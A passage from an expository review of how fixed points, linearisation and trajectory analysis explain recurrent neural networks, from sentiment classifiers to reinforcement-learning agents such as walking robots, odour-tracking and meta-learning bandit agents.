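One could simply run the network with the chosen input until it stops moving. This finds attractors, and running the dynamics backwards finds points that repel in every direction, but neither finds saddle points. Sussillo and Barak instead minimise a quantity that ignores stability:

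q(h) = ½‖F(h, x\*) − h‖²

x\* is the constant input, and F(h, x\*) − h is the step the network would take from h. So q is half the squared length of that step, and it is zero only at a fixed point. The optimiser repeatedly shifts h to reduce q while the network's weights stay the same.

When the one-unit memory runs from a state of 0.3, it moves up to the attractor at +0.957. A search from the same state ends at the unstable fixed point at 0, because the optimiser moves towards states where the network's step is shorter. The step is longest at about 0.44, and the optimiser reaches +0.957 only from starting states above that. The number of searches that end at a fixed point therefore doesn't measure the size of its basin of attraction.

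On the three-bit memory, the search found 26 fixed points: the eight attractors, 16 saddle points with one unstable direction each, and two points with four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test whether the saddles mattered, Sussillo and Barak chose one switch between memories and increased the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until the state passed it and settled in the new memory.

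A search can also stop at a state that is not a fixed point. The gradient of q is (J_rec − I)ᵀ(F(h, x\*) − h), where J_rec is the recurrent Jacobian and I is the identity matrix. The gradient is zero when the step F(h, x\*) − h is zero, but also when (J_rec − I)ᵀ maps a nonzero step to zero. Sussillo and Barak call a local minimum of this second kind a "ghost" because it often marks where a fixed point would appear if the network or its input were slightly different.

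A ghost can still serve as a memory. With a constant input of −0.55, the one-unit memory no longer has a fixed point on the positive side. A search started there can still stop at a state of 0.716, where q is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ and the state changes by only 0.0086 per step. If the unit holds +0.957 when this input begins, its state stays positive for 25 steps before turning negative. An agent could rely on that memory to cross a ten-step corridor, but an analyst who accepted only true fixed points would miss it.

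Because q usually has many minima, researchers run the search from many states. The software library CANNs, which includes a current version of the search, starts from 1,024 states by default and can add random noise to them to cover a wider area. Repeating the search with more starting states is a useful check, but no number of repetitions guarantees that it has found every fixed point. *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016) presents an alternative that traces curves through state space to try to solve the fixed-point equations globally.

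Starting the search from visited states makes sense only if the relevant fixed points are nearby. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023) calculated in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* that the fixed points and trajectories of a standard chaotic network model occupy separate shells of state space. Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth (2025) study the same problem in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* and note that even the location of the fixed points is unknown in high-dimensional systems. The model network is not trained for a task, but the 2023 result is a warning that if a policy's trajectories look chaotic, its fixed points may not be near the states it visits.

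### Deciding which points to keep

No numerical search reaches q = 0 exactly, so the analyst has to set a tolerance. CANNs keeps points with q below 10⁻⁸ by default. The network's step at such a point is shorter than 0.00014, and 175 steps of that length would move the state by at most 0.025. Whether that is small enough to treat the point as fixed depends on the distance between states that lead to different outputs.

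Tolerances from different papers are not always comparable. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also used 10⁻⁸, but they divided the squared step by the number of units instead of by 2. In a network of 256 units, their tolerance would allow steps up to 0.0016 long, about eleven times the limit when dividing by 2.

Too strict a tolerance on q can hide the mechanism. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires it to store two numbers. Their strictest search returned just two points, with q around 10⁻²¹. Looser tolerances revealed a whole plane of slow points, where position encodes the two numbers. The state drifts across the plane so slowly that tracing the drift took 1,000 seconds of simulated time, compared with about 30 for an ordinary trial. They then chose 2,000 points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰ and approximated the network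 by linearising it at whichever of these points was closest to the current state. A stricter limit would have made each linearisation more accurate but left parts of the plane uncovered.

Abulikemu and colleagues used a relative cutoff. From about 1,000 candidates for each delay period, they kept the 100 with the smallest steps. This guarantees enough points for every network, but the largest step allowed differs between networks. They had modelled each network's connections on one person's brain scan, and wanted to know whether networks based on more specialised brains had more stable memories. The largest eigenvalues were smaller in those networks, which suggests greater stability, with correlations of −0.42 and −0.38 for the two delays. But the cutoffs were also lower in those networks, so some of the apparent stability may arise because their points were closer to true fixed points.

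Many searches end at the same place, so the analyst next merges duplicates. CANNs merges points less than 0.001 apart and keeps the one with the lowest q. This works well for separate attractors but not for slow directions. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.999, the network's step is only a thousandth of the distance to the fixed point, so a candidate can be 0.14 away and still have a q below 10⁻⁸. A single fixed point may then appear as a row of points. Such a row is good evidence that the state moves slowly along a line, but the number of points in it depends mainly on how many searches the analyst ran.

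The optimiser sometimes ends at points far from any state the network visits, and CANNs discards these points by default. They seldom affect behaviour, but the analyst should check how many the filter removes. If it removes nearly all of them, the fixed points may not explain that network well.

The last step is to compute the recurrent and input Jacobians at each remaining point, which standard machine-learning software does automatically. Papers report eigenvalues in two conventions, which are easy to confuse. For an update rule that gives the next state, an eigenvalue of 1 means that a displacement persists. For a rule that gives the change in state, the corresponding value is 0. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, use the second convention. They trained networks to classify a noisy two-dimensional point in 24 ways at once,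 and found two eigenvalues near 0 at every fixed point. The networks thus retained an estimate of each of the two coordinates on a sheet of fixed points. Networks trained without noise did not develop this sheet.

### Reading the linearised network

Linearising the network around a fixed point h\* for zero input gives:

h(t) − h\* ≈ J_rec (h(t−1) − h\*) + J_inp x(t)

Here x(t) is the input that produces the state h(t), J_rec is the recurrent Jacobian and J_inp is the input Jacobian. The first term describes how the existing displacement from h\* changes, and the second describes what the new input adds. If the constant input isn't zero, x(t) is the input minus that constant.

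An input first displaces the state by J_inp x. Each later step multiplies that displacement by J_rec, so an input that arrives k steps before the end contributes

(J_rec)ᵏ J_inp x

to the final state. In a linear system the contributions of different inputs simply add up. The eigenvectors of J_rec split each contribution into separate parts, or modes:

(J_rec)ᵏ J_inp x = Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐᵀ J_inp x)

For each mode a, ℓₐᵀ J_inp x is the amount of the input that enters the mode, λₐᵏ is the fraction that remains after k steps, and rₐ is the direction in state space in which the network stores it. rₐ is a right (ordinary) eigenvector of J_rec, and ℓₐ is the matching left eigenvector. The two point in the same direction if J_rec is symmetric, but the Jacobians of trained networks generally aren't symmetric.

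A network with two units shows why both are necessary. Suppose that the first unit keeps 99% of its value at each step and also receives half the value of the second unit, which keeps 50% of its own value:

J_rec = [0.99 0.5; 0 0.5]

The slow mode has an eigenvalue of 0.99, and its right eigenvector is (1, 0), so the first unit holds the memory. Its left eigenvector is (1, 1.02). An input that raises only the second unit by 1 produces the states (0.5, 0.5), (0.745, 0.25) and (0.863, 0.125), and after ten steps the first unit is at 0.92. A reader who looked only at the right eigenvector would expect the network to forget this input. An input that changes the state by (1, −0.98) raises the first unit by 1, but its dot product with the left eigenvector is zero, so the whole change halves at every step and soon disappears.

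An eigenvalue is easier to interpret as a time constant:

τ = |1 / ln|λ||

This is the number of steps a displacement takes to shrink to 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.99 has a time constant of about 100 steps, and one of 0.5 has a time constant of 1.4 steps. Because of the outer absolute value, an eigenvalue of 1.01 also gives about 100 steps, although a displacement along that mode grows, so the eigenvalue is needed to tell growth from decay.

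Gradient-based attribution combines all of this in one number. If the vector w converts the final state into an output score, multiplying the gradient by the input gives wᵀ(J_rec)ᵏ J_inp x in the linearised network. Suppose one input puts 0.1 into a mode with a time constant of 1,000 steps, and another puts 0.72 into a mode with a time constant of 10. If both modes affect the output equally, each input scores about 0.10 when it arrives 20 steps before the end. At 100 steps before the end, the first still scores 0.09, but the second scores only 0.00003. The scores at 20 steps don't show this difference in persistence. The dynamical description does, because it separates an input's effect on arrival from how much of that effect the network keeps.

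The linear approximation holds only near h\*. To find out how near, one can compare the size of the linear term with that of the next term in the expansion, which contains the second derivatives. Sussillo and Barak did this for the sine-wave network, whose state circles far from the fixed points. The linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one on all 51 trajectories, which explains why the linearisation predicted the frequencies so well. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) goes beyond linear terms by using polynomials to describe the network's slowest movements on a spectral submanifold, a curved surface that extends from a steady state.

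When a trajectory passes several fixed points, the search for fixed points doesn't determine which linearisation to use at each state. The usual solution is to linearise around the nearest point. Smith and colleagues instead learn the linearisation during training, using what they call a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system. They train the recurrent network together with a small second network that takes in the current state and outputs a fixed point to linearise around. They also train the resulting linear model to perform the task. One penalty applies when the second network outputs points that aren't fixed, and another applies when the linear model's states differ from the recurrent network's.

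On the three-bit memory task, this linear model's error over entire trials was much lower than the usual method's error in predicting single steps. But the extra training also changed the network, giving it different fixed points from those of an ordinarily trained network, even when Smith and colleagues started from that network's finished weights. On a second task, in which the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, the fixed points stayed much the same. The method is therefore useful for building a network that is easier to analyse, but it may give the wrong account of a policy already in use.

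### A text classifier that keeps a running count

The study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues illustrates the full procedure. They trained four types of recurrent network on three text datasets to classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. It reads a review one token (roughly a word) at a time, then classifies it using a weighted sum of the network's final state.

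The same analysis of a text classifier also works on a policy, because it requires only recorded states and a differentiable update rule. Observations replace words, and action scores replace the classification. Unlike an agent's actions, the classifier's output doesn't affect its next input.

The researchers first recorded the hidden states for 1,000 test reviews. Two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance, while the states of untrained networks were spread over many more dimensions. During a review, the state moved from a central position in one direction if the review was positive and in the opposite direction if it was negative. Words such as "amazing" and "horrible" caused most of the movement, and neutral words had little effect. This suggested that the network uses a line attractor to keep a running total of the evidence. The researchers derived four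 predictions from this hypothesis.

The first was that the fixed points lie along a line in the same direction as the weights that produce the verdict. A search starting from visited states found about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸, and other thresholds gave similar results. The points formed a thin curve in the direction of those weights. A second method, which reconstructs a curve from distances between neighbouring points in the full state space, put the points in much the same order.

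The second prediction was that the state returns quickly to the line and then hardly moves. The researchers started the network from randomly chosen visited states and gave it no input, and its state almost stopped moving within a few steps. The eigenvalues were also consistent with this prediction. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the rest decayed faster. Reviews averaged about 175 words, over which a mode with a time constant of 1,000 keeps 84% of a word's effect and one with a time constant of 100 keeps 17%.

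The other two predictions are that positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions, and that the network adds up these pushes along the line. To test the first, the researchers computed J_inp x for individual words, which they had sorted into positive, negative and neutral with a separate word-counting classifier. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words barely moved it. The left eigenvector of the slowest mode separated the three groups in the same way, averaged over 100 words from each. To test the second prediction, the researchers compared the right eigenvector of that mode with the direction of the line. The two overlapped much more than random directions would.

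That last result is weaker evidence than it appears, because it largely follows from the existence of the line. If h\* and a nearby point on the line are both fixed, the update rule leaves the displacement between them unchanged, so that displacement is an eigenvector of J_rec with eigenvalue 1. The comparison with random directions is therefore an easy test to pass. The rapid return to the line and the separation of words by the left eigenvector are stronger evidence, because a network could have a line of fixed points without either.

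The researchers checked how well the linearised network reproduced the real one. For a single step, the error was about 10% of the length of the state vector. They consider this small, but if one word moves the state by only a fraction of that length, the error can be as large as the word's effect. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearised network classified whole reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM's accuracy, so linear dynamics can achieve most of the LSTM's performance even though the linearised LSTM is not an accurate copy.

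The researchers found a line attractor in nearly every combination of network and text. The main exception was the vanilla RNN, the simplest type of network, which developed an unstable oscillation on the Yelp reviews. However, counting words is also enough for most of this task. A classifier that counts words and ignores their order reached 93.4% accuracy on Yelp, against 95.1% to 95.8% for the LSTM and the two other gated networks. On a set of film reviews it scored 88.5% and beat all four recurrent networks. So the line attractor explains most of the networks' accuracy, but not their advantage on Yelp.

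### How "not" and "extremely" change the next word

A running total treats "not bad" as two separate words. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) examines how the networks do better. It studies a GRU, another network with gates, which had the highest accuracy on Yelp. Shuffling the words in each review reduced the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, so it uses word order. This loss is larger than the GRU's lead of 2.3 percentage points over word counting, probably because shuffling also creates misleading phrases, such as when it puts "not" in front of the wrong word.

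They first trained networks on an invented language with a few words. Each ordinary word had a value from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. The network had to output the running total. The network again developed a line attractor, but "extremely" and "not" pushed the state away from the line instead of along it. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", as long as each word's effect lasted.

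Moving off the line matters because the input Jacobian depends on the current state. The one-unit memory has a crude version of this property, since an input moves it much less once it has settled. In the sentiment network, the same word can have a different effect on the verdict when the state is off the line. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured this for each candidate word as

ΔJ_inp = J_inp(after the word) − J_inp(on the line)

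They calculated the overall size of this matrix for the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp reviews and kept those with a value above 0.1. The list included expected words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less obvious ones such as "zero", "two" and "worst". To see what a word did, they calculated how ΔJ_inp changed the effect of 100 positive and 100 negative words on the predicted sentiment. The word "the" changed almost nothing, while "extremely" strengthened the effect of both kinds. After "not", positive words became more negative and negative words more positive.

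A single plane accounts for 96.2% of the variance in the displacements these words cause, with negating words on one side and intensifying words on the other. The state returns to the line with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one direction of the plane and 4.3 in the other, so after ten tokens only about 2% and 10% of the displacement remain. "Zero" and "five" affect only the faster direction, which fits phrases such as "zero stars", where the modified word comes next. None of this is visible in a plot of the first two principal components of the hidden states, because the modifying words move the state in other directions. The researchers found those directions only by looking for changes in the input Jacobian.

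They then tested the mechanism by removing, at every step, the part of the hidden state that lay in the modifier subspace, here taken to be three-dimensional. The network still added up positive and negative words but stopped responding to "not" and "extremely", and its accuracy fell by about as much as it had after shuffling. Removing three random dimensions had a negligible effect. This is stronger evidence than the matching directions in the earlier study, because it shows that the network needs this part of its state to use context.

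The same analysis unexpectedly showed that the opening words of a review have more influence on the prediction, because the network's trained initial state lies far from the line and acts much like the word "extremely". Removing that displacement lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 test reviews, while removing a random one did not lower it. The last words also have more influence, because part of each word's effect fades over about 50 tokens and the review ends before theirs can fade. When the researchers added 50 blank tokens to every review, the network got only 20 more test reviews wrong, so the extra influence of the last words hardly matters for accuracy.

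Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then built these findings into a word-count classifier. They let 400 modifying words change the weights of the words that followed, with an effect that decayed exponentially, and gave extra weight to the beginning and end of each review. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, against 95.84% for the GRU, which closed just over 90% of the gap. On the film reviews the extended classifier scored 90.75%, between the GRU's 89.63% and the LSTM's 91.59%. These results show that a few readable rules about context are enough to achieve nearly the same accuracy as the networks. They don't prove that the classifier and the GRU judge individual reviews alike, and the classifier learned its weights from the data instead of copying them from the network.

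## What fixed points and trajectories show inside reinforcement-learning agents

An agent's actions change what it observes next, and the goal is to explain its behaviour over time. Most studies of trained agents still analyse the network alone, using the fixed-point search or plots of the hidden state, and then compare the result with the agent's behaviour.

### Three fixed points or seven in a walking robot

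In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) compared two controllers for a simulated four-legged robot to find out why some walking robots recover from a hard push and others fall over. Each controller receives 36 measurements, such as body velocity and joint angles, and sets the torque of 12 motors. Its memory is an LSTM with 128 cells. The controllers learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

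The two controllers differed in one training setting, the limit on how many earlier time steps the training algorithm traces errors back through to adjust a recurrent network's weights. The limit was 16 steps (320 milliseconds) for one controller and 4 steps (80 milliseconds) for the other. Training for both included random pushes of up to 0.23 times the robot's weight. In tests with much harder sideways pushes, the 16-step controller reliably recovered from forces of 3.5 times body weight in one direction and 3 times in the other. The 4-step controller reliably recovered from only 2.5 and 1.5 times body weight, and did worse than a controller with no memory.

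The fixed-point search, started from random states, found three fixed points in the robust controller: two attractors and a saddle between them, whose one unstable direction points towards them. The fragile controller has seven: two attractors, four saddles and one marginally stable point. As the robot walks, its hidden state follows a loop. The robust controller's fixed points lie in the middle of that loop, while the fragile controller's attractors lie farther out.

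The two robots also behaved differently when told to stand in place. The robust one balanced without moving its feet, and the fragile one kept stepping. Rush and colleagues attribute the stepping to the fragile robot's more complicated arrangement of fixed points, but those seven points describe the LSTM under a slightly different condition, when its input is zero. In the robot, an earlier layer adds constants to the signal, so the LSTM receives some input even when every sensor reads zero. Rush and colleagues expect that both robots would stand still if training had left those constants out. A state that reaches an attracting fixed point also stops moving, so repeated stepping requires either a limit cycle or an input that keeps changing. Repeating the search for fixed points with the input that the LSTM actually receives during standing would test the explanation better.

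The comparison also covers only one network of each kind. Two networks trained the same way from different initial weights might differ just as much in their number of fixed points. To show that extra saddles make a controller fragile, or even that the two tend to occur together, researchers would have to train many controllers and check whether the number of saddles predicts how well they recover from pushes.

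Rush and colleagues offer another possible reason for the difference in robustness. The robot's sensors report velocity but not acceleration, and a push causes an acceleration that lasts as long as the push does. The hidden state shifted noticeably during pushes, so it may encode acceleration. A 100-millisecond push fits inside the 320-millisecond training window but not the 80-millisecond one. They present this as a conjecture because they had not yet tried to decode acceleration from the hidden state.

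### Pushing the hidden state instead of the robot

The clearest result in the study came when Rush and colleagues displaced the hidden state along its leading principal components while the robot walked at 2 metres per second. A displacement in the direction the state was already moving shifted the phase of the gait, so the legs ran ahead of or behind their previous timing. The same displacement at a later step, when it pointed across the state's direction of motion, hardly changed the gait. In both cases the activity returned to its usual pattern in less than half a gait cycle.

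A limit cycle would behave this way. A displacement across the loop dies away, but a displacement along the loop persists because the state is still on the cycle and continues from its new position. The direction of motion was not the only factor, however, since displacements along the fourth principal component had little effect even when they pointed along the state's path.

According to the paper's abstract, the fragile robot also kept walking when the researchers set its memory to zero, which they interpret as a sign that it relies more on its sensors. That would fit its short training window. The evidence is stronger the longer the memory stays at zero, because a network can quickly rebuild its memory from new observations after a brief reset.

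An earlier paper on the same simulated robot, *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* (Rush, Jayaram and Humbert, 2023), tested pushes to the body instead. After a push lasting one time step, the hidden state returned to its loop within one to two gait cycles. The paper calls this confirmation of a stable limit cycle, but the result comes from a single run of one agent. The hidden state might also return because the legs resume their rhythm and the sensor readings then drive the network back to its usual path. Analysing the network alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so Li and colleagues define their limit cycles in the joint state of agent and environment.

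The earlier paper also provides indirect evidence that the network generates part of the rhythm itself. It uses a measure called tangling, which neuroscientists developed for recordings from monkeys:

Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)‖² / (‖x(t) − x(t′)‖² + ε)

Here x(t) is the state at time t, ẋ(t) is its rate of change, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Q measures tangling, and it is large when the system passes through two similar states but leaves them in different directions. A network running on its own cannot do this, because its current state alone determines the next one, so high tangling suggests that outside signals are driving the activity. The robot's hidden state was less tangled than its motor commands, both within one gait and across opposite movements such as walking forwards and backwards. As the commanded speed rose from 0.8 to 2 metres per second,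 the loops stretched but kept their shape, so the network had a separate loop for each speed. The 2025 review *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes similar rotating activity in the networks of a virtual rat trained by reinforcement learning.

### Agents that follow a smell

*Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that appears in a task with no built-in rhythm, unlike walking. A simulated source releases puffs of odour that drift on the wind, and an agent with roughly the speed and turning ability of a fruit fly has 12 seconds to find the source. At each of 300 steps, the agent senses the wind and the odour concentration where it is, then chooses how far to turn and move. The odour is patchy, so the agent often smells nothing even inside the plume. The researchers trained 14 recurrent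 networks, each with 64 units, using PPO and analysed the best five.

The agents' behaviour depends mainly on how long ago they last smelled the odour. If it was less than half a second ago, they move quickly towards the source or weave along the edge of the plume. After about half a second without odour, they make large movements, usually across the wind. After a second or more, they spiral or swing from side to side. Singh and colleagues call these three behaviours tracking, recovering and lost, and set the exact thresholds by eye.

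The agent's hidden state follows a funnel-shaped path during tracking and a loop resembling a limit cycle when the agent is lost. A region with no clear shape lies between the two and corresponds to recovering. Four of the five agents showed this arrangement.

Singh and colleagues found no fixed points in any of the networks and concluded that methods based on fixed points do not apply to them. But the networks must have fixed points. Each unit's value lies between −1 and 1, and for any constant input the update rule is a continuous map from that bounded region into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a map has at least one fixed point. The search may have missed it, or it may lie far from the states the agent visits. Fixed points can also be useful when trajectories loop. Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network never settled either, but the unstable fixed point inside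 each loop predicted the frequency of the oscillation.

A 2021 preprint of the study, *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues), also measures how quickly the network moves between the two regimes. The researchers chose a central point for each regime and counted the network as having entered a regime when its state came closer to that regime's centre than half the distance between the two centres. In four of the five agents, the hidden state took longer to reach the lost regime after the agent left the plume than to reach the tracking regime after the agent re-entered it. The lengths of the delays depend on the chosen threshold, but the asymmetry makes sense for a patchy smell, because the agent keeps its course through short gaps and soon resumes tracking when it meets the odour again.

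Some kind of timer would explain these switches, and the hidden state encodes the time since the last odour. It also encodes a running average of recent odour concentration, and a linear model based on the hidden state accounts for 91% of the variance in that average (R² = 0.91). The researchers trained a classifier to predict what the agent would do next. Using only the current wind and odour, it was right 49% to 74% of the time, depending on the agent. Adding the quantities encoded in the hidden state raised this to between 67% and 84%, and the time since the last odour was one of the two most useful inputs for every agent. The timer predicts behaviour, but other encoded quantities change along with it. Altering the encoded time and checking whether the agent gives up early would directly test whether the timer causes the switches.

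The two regimes do not explain at least one notable behaviour. After the wind turns by 45 degrees, the agents fly along the centre of the plume, which still partly follows the old wind direction, rather than straight upwind. Their direction must depend on something more specific than whether the network is in its tracking regime.

### Learning to choose, or learning not to

For some agents, the behaviour to explain is how they adapt to a new task. In meta-reinforcement learning, a network trains on many related tasks and receives its previous actions and rewards as inputs. After training, its weights stay fixed, so it has to store anything it learns about a new task in its hidden state. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) uses two-armed bandit tasks, in which the agent chooses between two arms on every turn. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other gives rewards that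 vary randomly around a mean μ, which changes from one game to the next.

The researchers drew μ from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.5, the uncertain arm is better in only about 2% of games. If σ is 2, it is better in about 31%. Finding out costs an average of one point per pull. For an agent that tries the uncertain arm n times in a game of T turns and then keeps to whichever arm looks better, the expected total is

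−n + E[(T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after those n pulls. When σ is small, or individual payouts are so noisy that a few pulls reveal little, the best value of n is zero. The optimal agent then always takes the safe arm, even in the occasional game where the other one is better.

Trained LSTM agents largely followed this rule, and Lange and Sprekeler found a matching difference in their hidden states when they plotted the first principal components, averaged over 100 games of 100 turns. In an agent trained where exploration is worthwhile, the states moved to one of two regions, depending on which arm was better. Two attractors would explain how this agent retains which arm is better. The states of an agent trained where exploration is not worthwhile moved to a single region, and a single attractor would explain why it behaves the same way in every game.

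The plots do not establish that these regions are attractors. The network receives its last action and reward as inputs, so an agent that keeps pulling the risky arm gets different inputs from one that keeps pulling the safe arm. Even a network with just one attractor for each input would then show two clusters. The network also receives a clock that advances every turn, so it never gets the constant input that the definition of a fixed point requires. Swapping the inputs mid-game and checking whether the state stays where it is would help separate memory from the influence of current input.

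Lange and Sprekeler also trained 1,000 networks on one setting close to the boundary, where learning was only slightly better than not learning. Some never tried the uncertain arm, while others explored and adapted. The networks differed only in their random starting conditions, so two agents with the same training can need quite different dynamical descriptions. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 networks learned similar strategies.

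### Remembering a place

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, searched for fixed points separately under different inputs. Their agents move along a track and must stop in an unmarked zone to receive a reward. A signal indicates the zone on half of the trials. On the rest, the agent can use only its own speed, so it must add up its movements to estimate where it is.

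While the agent moves, the network has a point attractor ahead of the state that represents the agent's current position, so the hidden state is always moving toward a position farther along the track. When the agent stops outside the zone, a line attractor replaces the point attractor and holds the estimated position until the agent moves again. Describing this change explains more than a single list of fixed points would, because it covers how the estimate advances and why it persists during a pause.

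Hawes and Nolan then tested whether the position estimate controls stopping. They held the first two principal components at values that normally correspond to a particular place. The agent never stopped when that place was far from the reward zone, but it stopped all along the track when the place was in the zone or just before it. The false position affected even trials with a signal, when the agent could have ignored its memory.

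The experiments also showed that a low-dimensional description leaves out activity the agent needs. The first four components were enough to track position, but the agent needed 15 to collect more than 99% of rewards, and more than 35 when its speeds differed from those in training. The sixth component accounts for only 4.1% of the variance, yet holding it constant cut performance on the unsignalled trials by 93%. Many weak connections correct the errors that the main position signal makes when speed changes suddenly. Hawes and Nolan described one representative agent in detail and compared 162 models with different designs, so their evidence is much broader than that from the two walking controllers.

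### Training by reward and training by example

All of these agents learned from rewards. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) asked whether learning from rewards affects the dynamics. They trained two groups of 250-unit networks on the same task. Each trial presents two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one is relevant. After a delay, the network must indicate whether the relevant signal was positive or negative. One group learned from rewards using PPO, and the other used supervised learning, in which the algorithm compares each output with the correct answer. Training ended when a network reached 95% accuracy.

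Kononov and colleagues identified the attractors by extending the signal until the network settled into a lasting pattern. The units pass on positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, so the network is linear as long as the same units stay active. If its largest eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude, the state settles at a fixed point. If the largest eigenvalues are a complex pair with magnitude above 1, the state spirals outwards until some units switch on or off and stop its growth. The researchers classify these cases as quasi-periodic, meaning the activity combines rhythms that never line up exactly, so it never quite repeats. But the eigenvalues describe only how the state leaves the fixed point, so they are not enough to tell quasi-periodic activity from an ordinary cycle or chaos.

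Supervised networks settled almost entirely at fixed points. Reward-trained networks had many more oscillating attractors, especially when the signals were weak and the correct answer was hard to tell. Starting from a wider range of random weights made oscillations much more common under reward training but had almost no effect under supervised training. The same difference appeared on a simpler task without the cue.

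Kononov and colleagues suggest that the oscillations help the network weigh ambiguous evidence, but acknowledge that they could be a by-product of training. Two features of the experiment favour caution. The supervised networks reached the same accuracy with hardly any oscillations, so the task does not require them. The researchers also found the attractors by prolonging the signal beyond its usual length, and a network in an ordinary trial might have to respond before it gets close to one. Suppressing the oscillations in a trained network would show whether they help, and the researchers propose this for future work. The difference between the supervised and reinforcement-learning networks may also be specific to PPO, because the study compared only one algorithm of each kind.

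In the reward-trained networks, two stable fixed points hold the final decision, one for each answer. Accuracy stays at 50% early in training and rises when these two attractors appear. Lambrechts and colleagues found the same connection between attractors and performance in their memory tasks.

### The hidden state as a belief

A map of attractors describes how the state moves but not what it stands for. The traditional answer is that the hidden state represents a belief, meaning a probability for each situation the agent might be in. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

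b′(s′) = η × O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T is the probability that action a leads from situation s to situation s′, O is the probability of the observation in the new situation, and η makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A standard example is the Tiger task, which has a tiger behind one door and treasure behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, finding the treasure gains 10, and listening loses 1. Suppose listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 80% of the time. After one sound from the left, the agent should believe with probability 0.8 that the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door would lose 12 points on average. After two sounds from the left, the probability rises to 0.94, and opening the right-hand door would gain about 3.5 points on average. An agent that remembers only this belief can do as well as one that remembers every sound.

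In *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021), Alver and Precup argue that meta-trained agents store beliefs about which task they face. They compared an ordinary agent with a second agent. After the first round of each task, they erased the second agent's memory and told it which task it was in. On a bandit where one of two arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, both agents guessed once and then chose correctly, averaging 9.5 points over ten pulls. The two agents also behaved alike in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other.

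This is weak evidence about the hidden state, because Alver and Precup compared only learning and behaviour. Their tasks also require only unusually simple beliefs. A single pull reveals which arm gives the reward, so the agent moves from complete uncertainty to complete certainty. It could store the answer with just two attractors, one for each arm, without representing any probability in between.

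In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) examined the hidden state of a network that predicted rewards but took no actions. Its input was modelled on experiments with mice, in which an odour precedes a reward by 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In one version the reward fails to arrive on 10% of trials, so the longer the wait, the more likely it is that none is coming. The researchers calculated the correct beliefs about 25 possible situations and tried to predict them from the hidden state with a linear model. In this version, the R² rose from 0.41 before training to 0.67 after it. In the version where the reward always arrives, it rose from 0.38 to 0.61. The network was trained to output only one number, the expected future reward, so the information about beliefs was not simply a copy of the training target. The hidden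 state matched the beliefs less closely in networks with few units, even when these predicted reward well.

The fairly high scores before training are a reason for caution, because an untrained recurrent network already contains traces of recent inputs, and a flexible enough decoder can calculate beliefs from them. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) therefore used a stricter, two-way test in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. They trained one network to convert the agent's states into correct beliefs and another to convert beliefs into the agent's states, and checked whether the converted states led to equally good actions. If the hidden state is equivalent to a belief, both conversions should work.

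Agents trained only on reward performed nearly optimally on most of the tasks, which included several bandits, easier versions of the Tiger task and a cart with a hidden goal. But beliefs did not accurately predict the agents' recurrent states, which differed between histories that lead to the same belief. In the Tiger task, for example, hearing the tiger on the left and then on the right leaves the same belief as not listening at all, because the two observations cancel out, but a network's recurrent state can still differ between the two histories. A good policy therefore does not prove that the agent stores only a belief.

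Kuo and colleagues obtained a much closer match to the correct beliefs by also training the agent to predict the next observation and reward, and by passing its hidden state through a narrow layer. This layer matched the beliefs better than the same layer in an agent trained on reward alone. The difference also affected behaviour in an eleven-armed bandit, where one arm pays little but reveals which of the others is best. The reward-only agent learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use the information. The agent with the added prediction goal learned the optimal policy.

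### The hidden state as a gradient of value

An agent may not need a full belief to choose an action. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose that the hidden state tracks only the part of the belief that affects the best action. They start from the value function V(x), which here is the total future cost from situation x if the agent acts optimally. The gradient of V measures how much this cost would change if the situation were slightly different in each direction.

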